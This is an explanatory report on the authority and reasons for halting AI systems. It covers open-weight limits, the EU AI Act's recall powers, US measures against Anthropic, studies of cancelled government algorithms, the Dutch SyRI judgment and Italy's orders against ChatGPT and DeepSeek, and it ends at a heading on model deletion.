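# Why governments halt advanced AI systems: reasons, authority and the argument that society is not ready

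## What it means to halt an AI system and who can order it

A halt is any decision that stops people from training, releasing or using an AI system, temporarily or permanently. Developers have halted their own products. Regulators and courts have also imposed halts, as did the US government in 2026 on national security grounds. The reasons range from unlawful use of personal data to fear that a very capable model could be misused. A halt may affect a single service in one country or a model everywhere at once. How far it can reach depends first on where the trained model is stored and who holds copies of it, and only then on the law.

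### Weights and who holds them

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. A training program sets the weights by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusting them slightly whenever the output is wrong, so that the next attempt is better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is essentially a very large file of weights. These capture what the model has learned, which is why, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, debates about openness in AI centre on who may have them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original.

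Most users send requests over the internet to a hosted model, whose weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can stop answering one customer, one country or everybody within minutes, without any user's cooperation, because it only has to change something on machines it already controls. The host of a closed model can also push a fix to everyone at once.

The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it by publishing its weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, wrote in 2024 that such developers "cannot rescind access to the weights". A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other means. NTIA's example is Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a network in which users fetch files from one another and no central server holds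 the only copy. Users can also ignore any corrected version the developer publishes. An order against an open-weight model can therefore stop its developer from distributing it and law-abiding companies from offering it, but it cannot bring back the copies people already have.

A provider can fully shut down a hosted model only while it controls every copy of the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but the report also cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Even after a shutdown, other models may have or develop the same abilities. The report estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap persists, halting a hosted frontier model (one of the most capable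 of its time) because of a dangerous skill would probably delay that skill's appearance in open models by months. This is a rough inference, since the lead in a particular skill may be longer or shorter than the lead on general benchmarks.

### From limited access to deletion

The mildest kind of halt limits who may use a system. In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, kept its Mythos Preview model running but gave access to only about 50 partners. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company restricted access because of the model's advanced ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

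A suspension goes further than a limit on access. It switches the system off everywhere or in a particular territory, with the intention of restoring it. The weights stay intact, so resuming is technically easy. A limit on access can turn into a suspension. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models in June 2026, the company disabled both for all its customers.

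The European Union's AI Act also defines withdrawal and recall, two terms familiar from product-safety law. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, withdrawal is any measure meant to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure meant to get a system back from those who already have it, take it out of service or disable it. The amendments of July 2026 changed neither definition, as the marked-up text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page shows.

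Both definitions cover an AI *system*, meaning the working product, rather than the *model* inside it. Yet Article 93 of the same Act, which the European Commission's *Article 93* page gives in its version of 27 July 2026, empowers the Commission to request that a provider "withdraw or recall the model". The definition of recall is easy enough to apply to a hosted model, because recall can mean disabling its use. It is awkward to apply to an open-weight model. Because the definition depends on what a measure aims to achieve, an authority could in principle order a recall that nobody can complete.

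Stopping the training of a model is even more intrusive. The authority has to intervene in the developer's own research before the model is finished, and it has to know that the training run is happening. Customers may not notice, because models already released are unaffected. Article 93 does not list this measure, unless the general phrase "mitigation measures" is read to include it.

Deletion is the last step and the only one that destroys the model itself. Some people speak of "disassembling" a dangerous AI, but the nearest legal term is model deletion, the destruction of a trained model. Lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement, after the remedy that makes a wrongdoer hand over the gains of the wrong. After deletion, a developer must train the model again from the beginning to get it back, but deleting a model completely, and proving it, is harder than it sounds.

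This ranking is based on how much a measure stops and how hard it is to undo, not on how much it harms the people concerned. Suspending a company's main product for a long time could easily cost the company more than deleting an old model that few customers still use.

### Four kinds of decision-maker

A developer can take any of these steps immediately and for any reason, but only with its own models and subject to its contracts and any legal duty to keep a service running.

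A regulator has the powers its statute lists. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without requesting a halt.

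A court can order a company to stop, or lift a halt that a government has imposed, but only when somebody brings it a case. Anthropic sought to have a halt lifted in 2026, with mixed results. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" under two separate statutes. In August a federal judge in California permanently blocked one designation, along with an instruction to defence contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. She found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which,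 as Harris and Cho note, allows the department to keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

When the executive uses national-security powers, it can halt a system by directive or letter, without waiting for a court or new legislation. Judges also tend to defer to it more in these cases. In April the same Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case ran. Fox News' *Federal appeals court rejects Anthropic bid to block Pentagon blacklist* (2026) quotes the order, in which the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military supply during an active conflict. But the judges called the company's objections substantial and expedited the case, so they deferred to the government for the time being without finding that it was right.

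### Five questions to put to a halt

That a body was able to halt a system does not settle whether it was entitled to. Five questions, on legal basis, reasons and evidence, proportion, equal treatment and review, make it possible to compare cases as different as a data-protection order and an export control:

1. Is there a law that gives this body this power?
2. Did the body give reasons and evidence?
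3. Was the measure no wider than the danger?
4. Does the body treat like cases alike?
5. Can someone independent review the decision and end it?

None of these is specific to AI, and all five have a basis in *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The Council's Committee of Ministers and Parliamentary Assembly both endorsed the update in May 2026, according to its *The Rule of Law Checklist* page. The Commission wrote the checklist for assessing a whole country's legal system, and describes it as a guide, not a set of requirements that are mandatory in all circumstances. Applying it to a single halt order is a modest adaptation, because much of the text concerns what makes an individual administrative decision arbitrary.

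The Commission is strict about legal basis: officials need authorisation to act, must stay within their legal powers, and must follow procedural as well as substantive rules. It is more flexible about reasons. The duty to give them extends in principle to administrative decisions, so that the person affected can understand the decision, but it has limits. The European Court of Human Rights requires even courts to answer only the arguments that decide the case. The Commission also wants the affected party to be heard before a decision is made. On evidence, it cites a Council of Europe recommendation that authorities may use their powers "only if the established facts and the applicable law entitle them". This standard is demanding for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those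 who wait for conclusive proof may leave society exposed. A halt based on limited evidence is therefore not automatically illegitimate, but the authority should at least be open about the limits of its evidence.

The checklist includes equality and proportionality as general limits on official discretion. Proportionality depends on whether a narrower step would have met the danger, such as blocking one function or one group of users instead of the whole model. Equal treatment matters because AI developers release rival models of similar ability within months of each other. If an authority halts one model and leaves a comparable one on sale, it should explain the difference. The Commission lists selective enforcement among the obstacles to applying the law properly.

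Review means scrutiny by a judge or another independent body, with remedies that people can easily find and use. The Commission insists on it even in a public emergency, when it also wants strict limits on the duration, circumstances and scope of each measure. Those passages concern declared states of emergency, so they apply only by analogy to a national-security order issued under an ordinary statute without such a declaration. The analogy is fair because in both situations the executive claims urgency, and a temporary measure can remain in force after the reason for it has gone.

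American courts reach much the same result under their own legal standards. Tannenbaum (2026) explains in *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* why the California judge first blocked the supply-chain designation, in a provisional ruling in March. The judge thought the designation was probably contrary to law and "arbitrary and capricious", the standard US courts use to strike down agency decisions that lack a reasoned basis. She also thought it probably denied the company due process and punished it for its public advocacy on AI safety.

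Developers fit the scheme less well. A company needs no statute to keep its own product off the market, and usually nobody can appeal the decision. However, the Venice Commission holds that rule-of-law requirements should apply, with adjustments, to private actors whose power is comparable to a state's. It is debatable whether any AI developer has that much power, but the questions about reasons and equal treatment are worth asking whenever a company alone decides who gets a powerful tool.

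### Defective, unlawful or too early

The not-ready argument is that a system should be withheld if defences, institutions or the public are not yet prepared for it, and that the halt should last until they are. The argument can apply even to a system that works as its makers intended and breaks no law.

Arguing that society is not ready for a system is different from saying that the system is defective or unlawful, as Anthropic's positions in 2026 show. When Anthropic said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, it was alleging a defect. When it objected that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, it was making a claim about the lawfulness of a use. With Mythos Preview, the worry was that the model was too capable while much software remained open to attack.

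The distinction affects how a halt can end. A developer can repair a defect or start complying with the law, but it cannot alone make hospitals update their software or make the firms that manufacture DNA to order screen their customers' requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses such measures under "societal resilience", the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. It found little concrete evidence on how well most of them work against harms from AI. A halt meant to last until society is ready therefore has no natural end unless its supporters say what readiness would consist of and who would certify it.

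## Public agencies that cancelled their own automated systems

Public agencies were cancelling their own automated systems years before the disputes over Claude, usually for simpler reasons than society not being ready. The software made mistakes, residents objected once they learned of it, or a court found the legal basis inadequate. An agency, like a developer, needs no special power to drop its own tool and seldom has to explain why, so these cancellations are hard to count.

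### Sixty-one systems and the reasons for stopping them

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic attempt to count the automated decision systems that governments have paused or cancelled. The team, from a research group called the Data Justice Lab, included any technical system designed to help or replace human decision-making. Between February and September 2020 they asked researchers and civil society groups for examples, and searched press reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They found 61 systems. For 12 of these, in policing, child welfare and fraud detection, they also collected court papers and audits and interviewed 23 people with direct experience of the systems.

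Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America, 11 in Europe outside the UK, 10 in the UK and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. Just over half (32) served policing and the courts, and another 12 dealt with welfare benefits and fraud. Governments dropped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The remaining 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition.

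The researchers recorded every reason they could find for each decision, so one system can count in several rows:

| Reason recorded | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including local bans | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
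| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems of procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |

Of the 19 cases in the row for legal action, only ten were legal challenges. In the other nine, city councils passed ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing. Eight of the legal challenges succeeded, one was still pending, and in the last the government stopped the system before a judge could review it.

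Agencies most often cancelled systems because they doubted their effectiveness, and these cancellations could be fairly orderly. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a predictive-policing system called PRECOBS for four years, commissioned an independent review and then decided not to continue. But agencies were slower to give up systems already in full use. They abandoned 31 such systems, 18 of them after a government review or legal challenge, and 17 of the 31 had attracted critical press coverage. Australia ran an automated debt-recovery scheme, known as robodebt, for nearly four years. It sent out thousands of incorrect demands to repay benefits, and the government kept using it after reviews, journalists and lawsuits had exposed the errors.

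### What the count cannot show

Redden and colleagues say that their list may not be exhaustive. Most governments published no register of the systems they used, so nobody knows how many were running in the same years, and the 61 cancellations cannot be turned into a rate. The method also favours cases that made the news, because a search of press reports would probably miss a pilot that a department quietly let lapse but would find a city's vote to ban facial recognition. Those votes increase the American share of the list. Some of the bans may not have been pre-emptive, since the police in those cities could already have tried a commercial service such as Clearview AI.

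The list contains only systems that governments stopped, so we cannot tell from it whether protest or bad press makes a cancellation more likely. That would require a comparison with systems that met the same criticism and survived. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) partly filled this gap in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a study of 40 campaigns against public and private algorithms, 24 of which had ended in abandonment. They chose well-documented cases from a range of fields, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. Most of the abandoned systems were dropped by their owners' choice, and few of those owners published their reasons. Consumer products were abandoned faster than tools that agencies used on people who did not know about them. Every case that ended through a court or an enforcement agency took much longer, often years. In Idaho, the lawyers for people whose Medicaid (public health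 insurance) benefits an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before reaching a settlement.

Chappidi and Singh (2026) give a newer and larger count in *To Build or Not to Build?*, though it measures something different. They searched a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025, and identified 91 systems that companies or governments had abandoned between 2016 and 2025, excluding any the owner later brought back. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 cases, outside criticism to 48 and legal concerns to 38. Technical problems, mostly poor performance, contributed to only 26.

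This differs from the earlier study, in which doubts about effectiveness came first, probably because of where the cases came from. People report a system to an incident repository because it has caused harm or a scandal, and seldom report one that merely performs poorly. When Chappidi and Singh surveyed practitioners directly, they collected 12 further abandoned projects, in which development problems, a category that includes unsuitable data and weak performance, came up most often. Twelve projects are far too few to settle the question, but they suggest that public records understate how often people drop a system because it doesn't work well enough.

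### SyRI: a secret risk model

In the case of the Dutch system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), a court acted when the agency itself would not stop. SyRI linked government files to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. From January 2014, its statutory basis was a section of the Dutch act on work and income agencies and a chapter of the decree under that act.

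The Hague District Court (2020) described how SyRI worked. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI for a project. They could supply data from 17 categories, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance status. A separate agency joined the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and compared the records with a risk model. The model assigned points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and excluded anyone whose total fell below a fixed threshold. One published example of a warning sign was having several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering multiple vehicles in a short time.

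The agency then decoded the records of people above the threshold and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who removed false hits and decided whom to report. A risk report was not proof of fraud, and no authority could impose a penalty based on it alone. But the report could stay in a register for up to two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person it named. The ministry had launched only five projects since 2015, and the State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

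In March 2018 a coalition sued the State. The coalition included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy organisations, an association of psychotherapists' practices and two well-known authors. The trade union federation FNV joined later. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, submitted a brief. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), he warned of threats to human rights "in particular for the poorest in society".

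### How the court reasoned from Article 8

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. A state may interfere with it only in accordance with the law and where "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, including the country's economic wellbeing. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court had to decide whether the State could justify the interference.

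The court sided with the State on SyRI's aim. It accepted that fraud undermines the solidarity on which social security depends, relying on uncontested estimates that welfare fraud alone cost between half a billion and one billion euros, and it agreed that the government should use new technology against fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had produced nothing, but the court held that the State did not have to prove effectiveness beforehand. A system can therefore apparently pass this part of the human-rights test without evidence that it works. By contrast, doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason agencies stopped their own systems.

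The court did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to count as "in accordance with the law", because it found that the legislation failed the next test, which required a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The legislation failed that test because of the State's secrecy. The government had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, on the ground that people would adjust their behaviour. The claimants alleged that SyRI used deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, while the State called it a simple decision tree. The court could not check either account. It assumed from what ministers had told parliament that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

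The court objected that nobody outside the government could verify SyRI. Without knowing how the model worked, a person named in a risk report could hardly mount a defence, and the court could not judge whether the safeguards addressed the risk that SyRI would single people out for their low income or immigrant background. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It also did not find that the system had falsely predicted fraud by thousands of residents, although Johnson and colleagues describe the ruling that way.

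The amount of data added to the problem. Only data in 17 listed categories could be used, but the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each participating body decided whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined files before a project began. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

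The judges left room for a government to keep its risk model secret if the law contained other safeguards to compensate. The independent review they found missing would be an obvious one. Parliament could therefore, in principle, have fixed the law by adding such safeguards.

The Hague District Court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the claimant organisations and the people they represented, and made that declaration enforceable at once. It left the general law on sharing data between agencies in force, and refused to order the State to disclose the risk models or destroy the data already collected. This remedy was narrower than much of the commentary implied. A UN statement reproduced in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), for example, described an order for an "immediate halt". Redden and colleagues list SyRI among the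 systems later cancelled.

This was a careful halt when judged by the questions about legitimacy. The court had clear authority, gave long reasons and limited its ruling to the provisions at fault. The weakness was the delay of almost two years between the summons and the judgment.

### Which reasons could apply to frontier models

These systems were far simpler than frontier models. SyRI added up points and compared the total with a threshold, and most of the others scored risks, matched records or recognised faces. None could write software or hold a conversation. They offer little guidance on what a government should do with a very capable general-purpose model, but some of the reasons for stopping them do not depend on how simple they were.

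Poor performance is one reason agencies cancel their own automated systems. Tech Monitor reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions dropped six AI prototypes after difficulties with scale, reliability and testing. The department's annual report had presented two of them as successful trials of generative AI. One of the two, A-cubed, was meant to help job centre staff guide people into work. When an agency cancels a tool that runs on a general-purpose model, the model remains available for other uses.

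The argument about verification is stronger for self-learning systems. The Dutch State could presumably have disclosed SyRI's indicators and scores, but chose not to. With a self-learning system, disclosure may not be enough. The court quoted an opinion by the advisory division of the Dutch Council of State, which warned that users of such systems do not understand why the software finds a link, so an authority relying on one cannot properly justify its decisions. A European government that used a frontier model to select people for fraud investigations would face the same objection. The court's reasoning would not apply to a company using the model to write code, because the state would not be intruding on anyone's private life. Privacy law can restrict private providers on other grounds, as when Italy's data-protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023.

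Dependence on a supplier is also likely to recur. In Indiana, a company held the state to its contract for an automated benefits system that had wrongly cut off thousands of people, and the two fought a long court battle. Los Angeles County gave up a child-welfare tool because officials could not see how it calculated a family's score. A supplier can also withdraw a hosted model, much as Clearview AI stopped offering facial recognition in Canada in 2020 in response to an investigation by privacy regulators.

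Agencies mostly stopped systems that worked badly or treated people unfairly. None of these cases involved the worry behind the restrictions on Mythos Preview, that a model works too well and outsiders will misuse it. The 13 American cities that banned facial recognition came closest to refusing a system in advance, but they were concerned about bias and inaccuracy.

An agency that cancels a system also ends only its own use of it. Johnson and colleagues recount that the maker of the predictive-policing software PredPol changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software. Public records requests revealed contracts with dozens of US cities, many of them previously undisclosed. SoundThinking, another police supplier, acquired intellectual property from the company in 2023 and was still maintaining versions of the software when the researchers published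 their study in 2024.

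## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

A government needs a legal power to stop a private company's service, though not to stop its own software, and in Europe data-protection law provides one. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), used this power against OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, on 30 March 2023. OpenAI blocked its Italian users and restored the service on 28 April. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that governs any organisation's use of personal data. It did not argue that ChatGPT was too capable or that Italians were unprepared for it.

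### The order and its four grounds

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed paying subscribers' names, e-mail addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry after press reports of the bug, according to its final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI said the bug may have affected 440 Italians.

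D'Emilio and O'Brien's *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* described the block as coming in the wake of this breach. But the order does not mention the breach, as the two machine translations in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* show. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, gave four other grounds. First, OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data. Second, it had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. The GDPR accepts only a few such bases, including consent, a contract and the company's "legitimate interests". Third, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, although the law requires personal data to be accurate. Fourth, OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 or over, but nobody checked users' ages, so younger children could receive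 unsuitable answers.

Stanzione acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority temporarily or permanently limit the processing of personal data, or ban it. He imposed a temporary limitation with immediate effect. It covered the data of everyone in Italy because OpenAI could not tell children from adults and because of the violations as a whole.

The order did not require OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI therefore blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the withdrawal on Twitter but said the company believed it followed all privacy laws, according to WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023).

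Blocking Italian users addressed only part of the order, which, read literally, also covered information about Italians that OpenAI had gathered from the web. OpenAI continued to offer models trained on that information in other countries. The Garante did not pursue this, and later treated the infringement as having ended with its urgent order. It also did not require OpenAI to delete the models, a remedy some authorities have used for unlawful data.

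### Acting before the inquiry was complete

Stanzione signed the order alone. The Garante has a board of four, but its internal rules let the president take an urgent decision if the board cannot meet in time. The board must then ratify the decision at its next available meeting, within 30 days. Otherwise the decision loses effect from the day the president adopted it. The board ratified Stanzione's order on 8 April.

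The order was provisional, so Stanzione could issue it before the inquiry finished. OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply, and faced fines and criminal penalties if it ignored the order. As a foreign company, it had 60 days to appeal to an ordinary court.

The order's weak point was its claim of urgency, which it did not explain. The lawyer Carlo Blengino raised this objection in a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, adding that nobody knew the reasons for the urgency. ChatGPT had already been public for four months, and OpenAI had fixed the bug on the day it discovered it.

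The Garante could have argued that waiting for the result of the full inquiry would leave ChatGPT's users in Italy unprotected. The service had 1.8 million monthly users there, an unknown number of them children, and the inquiry took another 19 months. Stanzione could have explained this in the order in two sentences, and he could probably have given OpenAI a few days to respond before issuing it without much added risk.

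### The conditions and the return of the service

On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante. OpenAI's managers spoke to the Garante's board by video two days later, and the company then asked the board to lift the order. On 11 April the board set nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The board would suspend the limitation if OpenAI met seven of them by 30 April. The other two, a public information campaign and a system for verifying users' ages, had later deadlines.

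According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions, and the Garante explained in a statement the same day why it had lifted the ban. The table follows each original ground to the final decision of November 2024.

| Ground in March 2023 | Main conditions for return | OpenAI's response in April | Outcome in November 2024 |
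|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A notice about training, visible before registration | New privacy policy, with links on the home, login and registration pages | Infringement |
| Legal basis | Consent or legitimate interest instead of contract; a way to object | Legitimate interest, with forms for opting out | Infringement: no proof that OpenAI chose a basis before it began |
| Accuracy | A way to have false data corrected or, failing that, erased | Requests by e-mail or form, with further research on correction | Referral to the Irish authority |
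| Children | An age gate based on users' own declarations | Refusal of under-13s; a declaration of parental consent for ages 13 to 17 | Infringement |

Most of these changes concerned notices, forms and registration pages. None required OpenAI to train a new model, and only the accuracy condition concerned ChatGPT's output. OpenAI was furthest from meeting that condition, so ChatGPT returned to Italy with one of the four objections largely unresolved. In November 2023 the company told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could and otherwise kept the affected person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

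OpenAI was less careful with the information campaign, which was due after the service returned. The Garante had required the company to agree the content with it beforehand. On 15 May, without that agreement, OpenAI published advertisements in two newspapers and cited an interview that its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had given to one of them. The Garante objected strongly, and in June it judged the company's revised plans for television and the press unlikely to reach enough people. For age verification, OpenAI hired Yoti, which estimates a person's age from a selfie or checks an identity document or credit card.

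The contrast suggests that the halt gave the Garante leverage, which it lost once Italians could use ChatGPT again. The Garante had suspended its order without revoking it, so it could have reimposed the limitation over the campaign, but it did not.

### What the block did to programmers' work

The block was sudden and applied only in Italy, so researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere who kept their access. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky did this within weeks in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared the change in Italy after the block with the change in other European countries over the same days. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

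They also found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing censorship, measured through Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. To estimate what would have happened without the block, they compared Italy with a weighted combination of other countries. Their explanation is that programmers quickly found a way round the block but lost working time doing so.

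Losing access to ChatGPT, then four months old, probably did not halve the output of Italy's programmers. According to the paper, there was no reliable data on how widely ChatGPT had spread, and two days is a short period for measuring work as irregular as programming.

The same economists reached a rather different result in a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), this time measuring the quality as well as the quantity of daily output from more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. This result deserves more weight because the sample is larger, and it makes the 50% figure a poor estimate of the halt's effect on Italy.

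Neither paper measures what would happen if programmers lost all access to AI, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. Programmers are also better than most people at getting round a block, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT's other users. The economists studied only the halt's drawbacks, so their figures don't show whether it protected children or anyone's data.

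### The fine and the Rome court

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of its 2023 worldwide turnover, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The fine included €9 million for the failings over information, legal basis and children, €5.68 million for the inadequate 2023 campaign, and €320,000 for failing to notify the Garante of the data breach that had started the inquiry.

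The Garante's final finding on legal basis was narrower than its original allegation. In March 2023 Stanzione had declared that OpenAI had no suitable legal basis for training on personal data. After the inquiry, the Garante concluded that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before training began. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a mass consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply with the GDPR before it starts processing personal data, however popular the product becomes. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal.

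In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the whole amount. The Garante then removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision altogether.

The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), depended on which country's authority was competent. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or only EU establishment in one member state answers mainly to that state's authority for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act on its own territory. But OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. By then the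 Garante had opened formal proceedings, but it did not reach a decision for another nine months.

The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before February 2024, and that it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. According to that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. She thought the Garante's distinction would create uncertainty and could split a single case between several authorities.

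She therefore did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out that the court never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. This is fair, but the judge had good reason to settle competence first. The more troubling consequence is that a company can move a pending case to another country's regulator by opening an office there.

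OpenAI had challenged only the November 2024 decision, so the judgment did not annul the urgent March 2023 order. To issue a similar order against OpenAI today, the Garante would normally have to use Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets an authority other than the lead authority take provisional measures for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection.

### DeepSeek and the reach of European law

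In January 2025 the Garante turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people had downloaded within days. This time, as Garante Privacy's *IA* records, the regulator began by asking the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China.

The companies answered on 30 January that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found the reply wholly insufficient. The same day, it ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy and opened an inquiry, according to Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

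By then DeepSeek had disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores and had restricted new registrations after cyberattacks, but Italians could still reach its website. The Garante therefore considered DeepSeek to be offering its service to people in Italy, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, even free of charge, and generally requires them to appoint a representative there. Under the GDPR's recitals, a website that Europeans can merely open is not enough, so DeepSeek's objection has some force. But DeepSeek had also distributed an app that Italians could download, so the Garante probably had the better argument.

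The Garante used Article 58(2)(f) again against DeepSeek, but imposed a "definitive" limitation (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). The word is odd because the Garante adopted the measure on the day it opened the inquiry and reserved the right to decide otherwise once the inquiry was over. The order also covered only processing within DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an Italian company could still run a copy on its own computers.

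### The two orders compared

Both orders had a fairly sound legal basis. The GDPR expressly empowers authorities to limit processing, and neither OpenAI in March 2023 nor DeepSeek in January 2025 had a recognised EU establishment that would have put another country's authority in charge. The annulment of the fine does not change this, because the court was reviewing a decision made after Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority.

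The reasons given for suspending ChatGPT were less detailed than those for acting against DeepSeek. Stanzione identified the legal provisions and the problems, but gave each problem only a sentence or so and did not explain the urgency. OpenAI had no chance to respond beforehand. DeepSeek did, and its refusal to accept that the law applied was itself a reason to act quickly.

It is debatable whether a nationwide halt was proportionate for ChatGPT. The Garante could have ordered OpenAI to add a privacy notice and an age gate within a few weeks, and halted the service only if it failed to comply. It demanded much the same things on 11 April, when the service was already offline. The best defence of the halt is that it worked, because OpenAI made changes within a month that it had not made in the four months since launch. A deadline would have been less likely to work against DeepSeek.

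Whether Italy treated AI developers equally is harder to assess. Other developers also trained language models on text from the web, and their models also made false statements about people, so at least two of the four grounds could have applied to them. ChatGPT's popularity and the recent breach are plausible reasons for starting with it, but Stanzione did not give either reason in his order. The difference between OpenAI's temporary limitation and DeepSeek's definitive one is easier to justify, because OpenAI offered to cooperate within days.

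Both companies had a right to go to court. OpenAI negotiated instead, and the Rome judgment's history of the case includes no challenge to the March order. Negotiating made commercial sense, since it restored the service in four weeks, while the later lawsuit over the fine took more than a year. But when a company settles to get its product back, no court tests the regulator's reading of the law. Three years after the March order, the Rome court had still not ruled on any of the order's four grounds.

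## Orders to delete a trained model

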